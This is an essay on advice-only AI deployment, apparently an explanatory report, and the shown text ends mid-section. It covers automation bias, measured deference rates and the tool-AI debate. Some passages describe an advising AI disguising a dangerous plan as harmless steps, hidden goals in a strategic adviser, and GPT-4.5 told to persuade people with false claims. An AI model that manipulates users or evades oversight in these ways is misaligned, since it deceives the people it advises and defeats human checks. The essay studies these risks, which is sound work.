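# What safety remains when AI only advises and people follow its advice

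## What advice-only use is, and why deference threatens it

Advice-only deployment is a use of artificial intelligence (AI) in which the system makes recommendations and only a person can carry them out. For example, a doctor may read a suggested diagnosis before writing a prescription, or a loan officer may read a suggested decision before signing. An acting system, by contrast, is an AI system that carries out steps itself, through software tools or machines. The usual reason for preferring advice-only use is that the person will refuse bad advice. Experiments have found that people often accept it, and a person who accepts everything filters out no bad advice. Some protection may remain even then, because a person takes time to act, can stop halfway or undo a step, answers to a court, and can ask a second adviser, and because the office can keep the advice on file.

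In advice-only deployment, an AI recommends actions and a person carries them out. For example, a company that pays a few hundred supplier invoices a week might have an AI model read each invoice, compare it with the order and recommend paying a certain sum into a certain bank account. A clerk, who alone holds the credentials for the company's account, then makes the transfer. If the model had the credentials and sent the money itself, the company would have an acting system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reserves the term "full autonomy" for AI that both makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. It also distinguishes choosing goals, which the human user does, from choosing the steps towards them, which an AI agent does for itself. The adviser in the payment office may be just as free to work out whom to pay and how much, but it cannot make the payment.

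One common design is close to the line between advising and acting. The software prepares a transfer, and a clerk clicks to approve it. If the software then sends the money, it is an acting system that requires approval, although the clerk's working day may look much the same as it would with software that only advises.

### From wrong advice to harm

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number, and the model recommends paying €48,000 into it. The path from that error to the company's final loss has five links:

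1. Wrong advice: the model recommends the payment.
2. Adoption: the clerk accepts the recommendation.
3. Action: the clerk sends the money.
4. Discovery: somebody learns that it went to the wrong place.
5. Repair: the company asks the bank to recall the transfer and gets back what it can.

Discovery might come on Friday, when the real supplier phones to ask where its money is. That call is an outside signal, meaning evidence of an error that comes from somewhere other than the adviser or the person who trusts it. If the AI makes the payment itself, there is no adoption step, because nobody has to accept anything before the money leaves.

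The familiar defence of advice-only deployment is a claim about adoption. It runs like this:

1. The adviser sometimes errs.
2. The person notices the error.
3. Having noticed, the person refuses.

Bad advice seldom leads to a bad action if the person notices the error, since a clerk who sees that an account is false has every reason not to pay. Automation bias makes noticing less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong direction from the system, as when the clerk pays €48,000 into the false account although the supplier file on her desk has a different number. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the system gave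 no alert, as when the model misses a duplicate invoice it should have flagged and the clerk lets it through.

Kahn and colleagues retell a case that involved no AI, in which a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence against the system, its users preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blames management rather than the technology. That seems right, and it counts against the defence above, because the contrary evidence existed and people discounted it.

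Harm depends on what people do, whatever they feel about the machine. For this reason, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as behaviour. They point out that it can come from a wish to save time or reduce workload as well as from trust. A clerk who doubts an invoice but follows the AI's recommendation to pay it, because forty more are waiting, has still deferred. The deference rate is therefore the share of wrong recommendations that the person acts on. It counts only errors of commission, so a low rate is not evidence that the clerk catches problems the model fails to flag.

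No single deference rate holds everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their choices. Rates of 50%, 80% and 100% will serve as working values, not as estimates for any particular office.

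### The tool AI debate

The hope that an advising AI would be inherently safe is older than today's language models. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. He said a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then executes the action, while a tool gives the user a summary of the calculation, with the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it. He thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all software, and so could simply leave the execution step out.

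Karnofsky's case rests on two separate claims. The first is that a tool has no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. The second is that the user can discard its output. Deference removes the second safeguard but does not affect the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute, objected to the summary. A chess program can name a move, but the full reason for it is a search tree of billions of positions. An advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, but no human could verify that the protein folds as predicted, so the user would have to trust the answer. He added that much software, such as a car's stability control or a program that trades in microseconds, runs without consulting a human because human input is impractical or adds too little. He admitted that he had not made much progress in saying precisely what a human's approval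 of a machine's suggestion gains, or how much.

Stuart Armstrong raised the same problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A very intelligent tool would present a dangerous plan as a list of small, harmless-looking steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing certain commands. The reader would be judging a summary because the plan itself would be beyond her. Armstrong did find one real difference from an agent. If a disguised plan required people to kill a series of named individuals, they would grow suspicious after the first two and stop. This protection works even if nobody judged the advice well at the outset, as long as the harm becomes visible while there is still something left to stop. It might therefore work against a long run of odd transfers, but not against a single transfer to a false account. Armstrong concluded that a tool is slightly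 safer than an agent, "but not by much", partly because a capable planner would favour plans that nobody wants to halt until it is too late.

Two years later, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong wrote that if people consult a tool often and always end up following its advice, the tool is an agent by an indirect route. Users can also turn a tool into an agent on purpose. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely giving a program the power to act, with as little human input as possible, once it answers a question reliably.

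In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the proposal around Karnofsky's other argument for it, the absence of a goal. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain observations and estimate the probability of answers, instead of learning to imitate or please people. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to a system. Advice-only deployment reduces affordances, while the Scientist AI design is meant to reduce goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues concede that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances through the people who operate it.

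They also describe how a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice, reporting what happened and asking again. A payment office comes close to this in its ordinary business. The clerk asks the model, pays, and records the payment in a ledger that feeds into the model's next recommendation. The loop breaks only when she refuses a recommendation, which never happens at 100% deference.

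Work on the Scientist AI has since moved to LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio. In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which gives a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. According to LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The false invoice is an honest mistake, at least on the model's side, so the clerk could still pay the fraudster even if the Scientist AI succeeded completely. The Scientist AI would help against a strategic adviser, an AI that chooses its advice to bring about an outcome its users do not want. It offers no such assurance against a mistaken adviser, one that errs without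 intending any outcome.

### Advisers, agents and tired overseers

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in the Gulf Times, makes a case for advisers that leans on the human veto more openly. He asks the reader to imagine a company whose AI negotiates prices and never gives way. If every company had one, he argues, every dispute would go to the brink. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a human would decide whether to take it. The argument needs a negotiator who sometimes says no. One who follows the adviser every time takes the hard line every time, and Acemoglu's two worlds then bargain in much the same way. (He has other reasons for preferring advisers, among them that people learn by making decisions and that autonomous agents would automate more jobs, and these do not depend on anyone catching errors.)

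*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such a negotiator would last. An AI agent working under human supervision asks for approval so often that its user stops looking closely at the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Long use also weakens the skill needed to check them. Developers may then train the next version on those careless approvals, which rewards outputs that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues take the core of this argument from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Their position paper relies partly on users' own reports for its evidence on AI agents, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

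This fatigue doesn't depend on the machine acting, so it could also develop when the machine only advises. A clerk who gets three hundred recommendations a week, nearly all of them right, could learn to say yes just as thoroughly as one who gets three hundred requests for permission. Mitchell and colleagues do give some reason to prefer advice. They note that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas the supervisor of an agent must keep track of a many-step plan while it runs, which is much harder. A clerk with one invoice and one recommendation is closer to the search engine user.

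They argue that some of their remedies do not rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment, and so keep working as it declines. These are breaks, job rotation, audits, separating the overseer from those who profit by approval, and "canaries", which are known errors that a manager plants to see whether the overseer catches them. They reason this from the design of the measures and report no trial of their own. A missed canary does not stop a payment, but it gives a manager a direct way to estimate the deference rate in her own office.

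### What residual benefit measures

The same distinction applies to advice-only deployment as a whole. Comparing the account number with the supplier file and declining to pay both need the clerk's judgement when she decides. Other benefits need only that she, rather than the model, makes the payment. If she makes transfers on Thursdays, Monday's recommendation waits three days. The office can file the advice next to the payment, and the company has a named person who paid. The company can also hold any invoice on which two models disagree, whatever she thinks of it. None of this requires her to doubt the model, though the three-day delay helps only if a warning arrives from elsewhere in that time and somebody acts on it.

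Residual benefit is the reduction in harm that advice-only deployment still gives at a stated deference rate. In the payment office it takes four quantities. Let *L* be the total value of the wrong payments that the model recommends, and *d* the deference rate. Let *s* be the share of the wrongly approved money that the company stops or recovers without any help from the clerk's judgement, and *a* the share that it stops or recovers when the model pays directly. The acting system loses *L*(1 − *a*). The advised clerk loses *Ld*(1 − *s*). The residual benefit is the difference, which rearranges to:

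*B*(*d*) = *L*[(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) + *d*(*s* − *a*)]

The term with (1 − *d*) is the value of her refusals, and it falls to zero as deference becomes complete. The term with (*s* − *a*) is the value of her mere presence. It grows with deference, because the more bad advice she accepts, the more there is for the other protections to catch. With invented figures of €100,000 for *L*, 30% for *s* and 10% for *a*, the acting system loses €90,000, and the clerk compares with it as follows:

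| Deference rate | Loss with the clerk | Residual benefit | Part from refusals | Part from presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €35,000 | €55,000 | €45,000 | €10,000 |
| 80% | €56,000 | €34,000 | €18,000 | €16,000 |
| 100% | €70,000 | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

The bottom row assumes that *s* stays constant as deference rises and that *a* stays low. But if the supplier's complaint goes to the same clerk, and she trusts the model over the caller, *s* falls too. A company could also raise *a* by giving the acting system its own waiting period and recall procedure. If *a* reached *s*, the last figure in the table would be zero. As the deference rate approaches 100%, the refusals disappear and only the gap between *s* and *a* remains, so the open question is how large that gap is.

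## How often people follow wrong AI advice

An office cannot use its own records to measure how often people follow wrong AI advice, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. Experimenters can measure this by choosing tasks with known answers, having the AI recommend a wrong answer on some of them, and counting how often people follow it. In experiments published in 2026, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed ranged from 6% to 96%. Much of the variation comes from what people already knew about the task and whether they were told how earlier advice had turned out.

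### How experimenters measure deference

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles of a type that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.) Two thirds of the participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle, and hidden instructions made it right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. They opened it about half the time. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

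Only the 79.8% figure, for wrong advice, is a deference rate. Agreement with right advice isn't evidence of automation bias, since a person who carefully checked every answer would also agree with it. The 13-point gap between the two figures measures how well people told good advice from bad. A clerk who refused a random fifth of recommendations to pay invoices would also have a deference rate of 80%, but her gap would be zero, because she would hold up a fifth of both the honest and the false invoices.

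The rate also depends on which cases the experimenter counts. The 79.8% covers only puzzles on which the participant chose to open the chatbot. Across all puzzles where wrong advice was available, participants followed it about 42% of the time. The higher figure fits the payment office better, because the clerk gets a recommendation with every invoice, whether or not she asks for it. That figure may still be somewhat too high for the clerk, because participants who trusted AI more also opened the chatbot more often.

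A person can also reach the AI's wrong answer unaided. Shaw and Nave's chatbot made the mistake that each puzzle tempts people to make, and participants with no AI solved only 46% of the puzzles, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be hard to diagnose. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Seeing it therefore accounts for an estimated 17 percentage points, and with so few cases even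 that difference could be chance.

The 17 points are the relevant figure for whether the AI makes doctors worse. For comparing an advised doctor with an AI that acts alone, the deference rate is 55.8%, because the wrong treatment goes ahead whether the doctor copied the AI's mistake or made it independently.

### Advice against what people already know

A stricter method is to record each person's answer before and after the advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's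 GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, to test whether they would change their answer.

When participants felt unsure about the test question and nobody had revealed the right answers along the way, they took the adviser's answer about nine times in ten. The adviser's record made no difference. Participants took its answer 89% of the time when it had been wrong four times in a row, and 90% when it had been right four times. Half of the test advice here was right, but people accepted it no more readily than the wrong half. These figures overstate the adviser's influence, since a person who is nearly guessing may switch answers for no reason. Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were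 unsure switched at random about 40% of the time.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues took the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. At that level of confidence, about 3% of people should switch answers at random. Among participants who got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question talked 48% out of their correct answer, and one that had been right every time talked 38% out of theirs. That difference could be due to chance.

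Knowledge protects people, but only partly. When Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments, their model predicted that an AI would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, and 60% of people who were right and 90% confident. This is a problem for advice-only deployment, because people tend to ask for advice on things they don't know. A clerk who has paid the same supplier every month for six years may remember the account number, but when the supplier is new she has nothing to check the recommendation against.

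The form of the advice also mattered. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line stating which answer was correct, instead of having a conversation. The line persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for a conversation. A recommendation on a payment screen is more like the line, so a clerk who knows the right account might do better than the 48% suggests. However, Jones and colleagues tested the line only on people who were sure of their answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works on someone who has no idea.

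### The loss of "I don't know"

People who lack the knowledge to judge advice could still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether they do, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could decline to answer any of six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these details because the language model in the experiment almost always got them wrong.

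In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as it would in the payment office, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one of the experiments, and the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

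Some of those lost correct answers must have come from people who would have got the question right by themselves. But the results do not give a deference rate, because Marcoccia and colleagues report how often people were right and how often they declined to answer, but not how many of the wrong answers were the AI's. Subtracting the two reported rates from 100% shows that participants without AI gave a wrong answer to roughly 45% of the questions, and the AI raised this to roughly 90%.

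A clerk who is unsure which account an invoice should list will phone the supplier or ask a colleague, which can prevent an error she hasn't spotted. If AI advice removes her doubt, the office loses that check. The finding is limited because the AI was almost always wrong and the questions were of a narrow type. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

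### Feedback about earlier advice

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback sometimes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In the third experiment, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the participants the correct answer after each discussion. An adviser that had already made four errors persuaded these participants only 21% of the time on the final question, which was not clearly more than random switching. With the single line instead of a conversation, the figure fell to 6%.

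On the final question, participants had started with the right answer and the adviser was always wrong. When feedback had shown that the adviser was right four times before, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow a good adviser's occasional error.

Offices mostly keep advisers that have good records. A clerk who has watched hundreds of recommendations turn out right is therefore likely to follow wrong advice at a rate closer to 67% than to 21%. The first experiment supports this. When unsure participants received feedback, they followed an adviser with a perfect record 96% of the time when it argued for a false answer, though that group had only 24 people. Under the same conditions, participants still followed an adviser with four straight errors 61% of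 the time, counting true and false answers together.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser starts high and falls when people see it fail. In their fourth experiment, a good record did not significantly raise the AI's success above its level in the first discussion. They point out that this comparison is not quite fair, because the advice in the first discussions was more often true. In an exploratory analysis with a better-matched baseline, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%.

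All this feedback was immediate and certain, which is rare in medicine. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The classification was wrong, because the medicine worked equally well in both groups. The physicians saw each patient's result, which gave them enough information to discover the error, but they struggled to do so. This may be partly because a medicine of middling effect helps some patients and not others, so no single result exposes a wrong classification. A payment to a false account is easier to detect, since one call from the supplier reveals it, but that call may come weeks later.

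### Money and time pressure

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered half of them $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Among those who opened the chatbot, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 80% to 58%. Agreement with right advice rose slightly, from 88% to 92%, so people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just warier. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

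In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the payment. Some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often when money was at stake, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next. Correct answers among people with AI rose by five to seven percentage points, but the money did little to restore "I don't know" answers. Even when reminded of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

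A ten-cent stake made people more willing to overrule the AI but only slightly more willing to admit ignorance. That is a weak incentive, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger stakes or damage to a person's reputation would have more effect. A clerk who pays a fraudster risks losing her job and perhaps being sued, so she may take much more care. These experiments can't show whether that care would improve her judgement or only make her worry more.

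Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave gave people thirty seconds per puzzle, those who opened the chatbot followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for people with no limit. But time pressure made people who rejected a wrong answer more likely to replace it with a wrong answer of their own. This matters more for a doctor, who still has to find the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, than in the payment office, where a refusal is enough to keep the money safe.

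### Expertise, and judging before seeing the advice

In the best-known experiment on experts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

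Experience helped a good deal, but even experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images that came with bad advice. Because the grading scale has several steps, a radiologist could be wrong without copying the AI, so these error rates do not exactly measure how often radiologists followed its advice. Sánchez treats such evidence as a signal that calls for further study because it comes from single or simulated experiments. His review also covers a trial in which physicians trained in how AI works still accepted wrong advice from a language model.

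A popular remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 doctors and final-year medical students, who classified forty recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in earlier tests, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

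The AI's recommendation was wrong for each of the last ten sounds. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong classification agreed with the AI. Participants were right 58% of the time, a deference rate of 42%. The remedy of having people judge before seeing the advice appeared to backfire. Those who judged first agreed with the AI on 48% of these sounds, compared with 35% for those who saw the advice first.

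The unaided answers of the people who judged first stayed about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they grew less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the AI had got worse, while 18 said so when the experimenters asked directly about changes in the system.

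The result does not establish that judging first is harmful, because each group had only 24 people, everyone met the blocks in the same order, and the last block gave a further clue that something was broken by pairing each sound with a picture from a different recording. But it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that many people gave up correct answers after hearing advice, even though all of them had answered first. A first judgement gives people something to compare with the advice, but they may still decide that the machine is more likely to be right.

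### People also reject good advice

The participants who followed bad advice on heart sounds also rejected good advice. In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of the sounds and the people using it were right on 81%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The gap was wider in a trial in Sánchez's review, where GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%.

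*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with five cardiologists and 200 heart scans. The AI correctly identified all 100 cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve. When the cardiologists saw its results, they did not diagnose the condition more often, but they agreed with one another more and referred more patients for further tests. A doctor who is not convinced by advice can still act on it by ordering such tests. Brescacin works for Echo IQ, a company in Sydney.

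A general bias for or against machines does not explain this. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment, found that physicians given correct advice on X-rays rated it more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human radiologist. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers without telling participants which they had. The AI won 83% of its discussions and the humans won 65%. Nearly all the participants who had the AI guessed that it was an AI.

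On the final question, the humans in that experiment won 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while the AI won 78% and 63%. A person who has to defend something false often does it badly, which gives the listener a clue. The AI gave fewer such clues, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference between humans and AI was real.

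A low deference rate does not prove good judgement. A manager could lower the rate by telling staff to distrust the model, but they might then reject sound recommendations as well as bad ones. This could lead to late payments in an accounts office or missed diagnoses in a hospital.

### Why 50%, 80% and 100%

The experiments that allow a direct count of wrong advice followed give these rates:

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong advice followed |
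|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Unsure of the answer; adviser with a good record; feedback | 96% |
| Shaw and Nave | No reward or feedback | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave | Thirty-second limit | 72% |
| Jones and colleagues | Sure and right; adviser with a good record; feedback | 67% |
| Shaw and Nave | Reward and feedback | 58% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family doctors with hard cases | 56% |
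| Jones and colleagues | Sure and right; adviser with a bad record; no feedback | 48% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Heart sounds; AI always wrong | 42% |
| Jones and colleagues | Sure and right; adviser with a bad record; feedback | 21% |

None of these rates is an estimate for a workplace, and it is hard to tell whether workplace rates would be higher or lower. Several things suggest they would be lower. Jones and colleagues barred participants from looking anything up, and the doctors classifying heart sounds had no patient to examine, whereas a clerk has the supplier file on her desk. She also knows her trade, while most of the experiments outside medicine used students or people recruited online for a few minutes of puzzles. Most of the advisers that Jones and colleagues tested were instructed to persuade, which a mistaken adviser would not try to do, though a strategic one might.

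Other factors suggest that people follow wrong advice more often in practice than in the experiments. Errors were very common there, making up 30% of the suggestions in the mammography study and about half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's. If a clerk gets three hundred recommendations a week and 1% are wrong, she sees only three bad ones, so she gets little practice at spotting errors. The model also has the kind of record that made its rare mistake so persuasive to the participants who received feedback. And because she does this for years, approval fatigue has time to set in, which an hour-long experiment would miss.

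How often people follow wrong advice also depends on how easy the error is to spot, which the experimenter chooses. Anyone who looks can easily catch an account number that differs from the one on file, but the person whose job is to check a diagnosis may be unable to spot a subtle error in it. The same clerk could have a deference rate of 10% for one type of error and 95% for another, and a single average would hide this difference.

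The calculation uses three round figures for how often people follow wrong advice: 50%, 80% and 100%. The 50% rate represents people who know something about the subject or have a reason to be careful. Five of the nine results in the table lie between 42% and 67%. The 80% rate represents people who have little basis of their own for judging the advice, and it matches what Shaw and Nave found when they offered neither money nor feedback. The 100% rate is a limiting case that no experiment in the table reached.

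Rates below 50% clearly occur. At 21%, the person would reject most wrong advice, and the usual defence of advice-only deployment would largely hold. The working values deliberately exclude such cases because they are meant for offices where that defence fails. An office that uses canaries to measure its own rate should count the canaries separately for each type of error.

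## The time between advice and action

A clerk who follows every recommendation still takes time to do it, and that time can reduce harm in two ways. A warning may arrive from somewhere else before she acts, and because she works slowly, she takes fewer wrong actions before somebody discovers the error. How much each reduces harm varies greatly between kinds of work.

### Waiting for a warning

Suppose the model has recommended paying €48,000 into the fraudster's account and the clerk intends to pay. The money is safe only if an outside warning arrives before the payment. For example, the bank might circulate a list of accounts that fraudsters use, or the real supplier might warn its customers about fake invoices sent in its name.

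Let *r* be the average rate at which such signals arrive, and *T* the time between the recommendation and the payment. To find the chance of at least one signal, divide *T* into *n* short slots, each with a probability *rT*/*n* of bringing one. The chance that every slot is empty is (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the slots get shorter. The chance of a signal within *T* is therefore:

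1 − exp(−*rT*)

If the office can expect one signal every ten days, on average, the chances are:

| Time before payment | Chance of a signal |
|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 0.001% |
| One day | 9.5% |
| Three days | 26% |
| One week | 50% |
| Two weeks | 75% |

A clerk who approves each payment ten seconds after the AI recommends it gets almost no protection from the delay. If she pays only on Thursdays, there is a 26% chance that a warning will arrive before she acts on Monday's recommendation. A second week of waiting adds only half as much protection as the first, because a warning has often already arrived by then.

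The rate *r* should include only signals that can arrive before the payment. The supplier's phone call on Friday does not count, because the supplier calls when its money fails to arrive, and holding the payment longer would not make the call come sooner. An office that learns of nearly all its errors through such complaints would gain very little by holding payments for a month.

If *h* is the probability that somebody acts on a warning, waiting stops a share *h*(1 − exp(−*rT*)) of the wrong payments. If a fully deferential office waits a week and somebody acts on half of all warnings, the office would save about €25,000 of every €100,000 that the model wrongly recommends.

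### Human pace

A clerk who takes two minutes over each case completes 240 in eight hours. Software that handles ten cases a second completes 288,000. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong and nobody notices for those eight hours, a clerk who accepts every recommendation makes 2.4 wrong payments on average, and the software makes 2,880. In general, the number of wrong actions before discovery is the deference rate, times the share of recommendations that are wrong, times the number of cases per hour, times the hours until discovery. Cutting the clerk's deference rate from 100% to 50% would halve her errors, but even at 100% she makes 1,200 times fewer than the software because she works more slowly.

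Human slowness limits harm only when there is too much work to finish before someone notices the error. The payment office has about three hundred invoices a week, which would take the clerk ten hours and the software thirty seconds. Either could have paid all the week's false invoices by the time the supplier complains on Friday. Speed matters much more when there are very many cases, or when a fault can create new actions by itself, as when a program sends the same order repeatedly.

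The protection also shrinks as more people carry out the same advice. If 1,200 clerks follow one model, together they work as fast as the software, and a single clerk who releases 1,200 payments with each click does too. If a million people each ask a chatbot one question a day and follow its advice, a 1% error rate produces 10,000 wrong actions a day, even though each person acts at human speed.

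*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, points out that military AI systems can vastly increase the number of potential targets even when a person makes the final decision. They can also shorten the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike, from hours to minutes or even seconds. The column describes a similar effect in offices, where AI agents increase the pace and volume of work that people must review. An employer who bought the AI to get more work done is unlikely to want to return to the old pace.

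### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its software sent erroneous orders to the market at machine speed, without a person approving each one. The software was not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

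Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When orders reached that server on 1 August, the old code ran. It no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's request. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

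Knight's faulty program made nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person following an equally faulty program's instructions, and entering one trade every two minutes, would have made 22 in the same 45 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the safety gained by having a person enter the trades, because nobody could have run Knight's business by hand. Its router normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares.

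Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, so they had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted. In the formula, *h* was zero even though the warning arrived in time.

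After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and Knight had no procedure to guide staff through such an incident. The router kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old code as well.

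The SEC pointed to several cheap precautions that Knight lacked, including a second technician to check the installation and a control to compare orders leaving the router with those entering it. Slowing trading to a human pace is therefore only one way to limit this kind of damage. An automatic stop would have limited it without slowing Knight's trading.

### The false alarm of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, ran the computers that would warn of a missile attack. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack got into the live warning display. A few minutes were enough to expose the error. As in advice-only deployment, the computers could raise the alarm but only people could respond to it.

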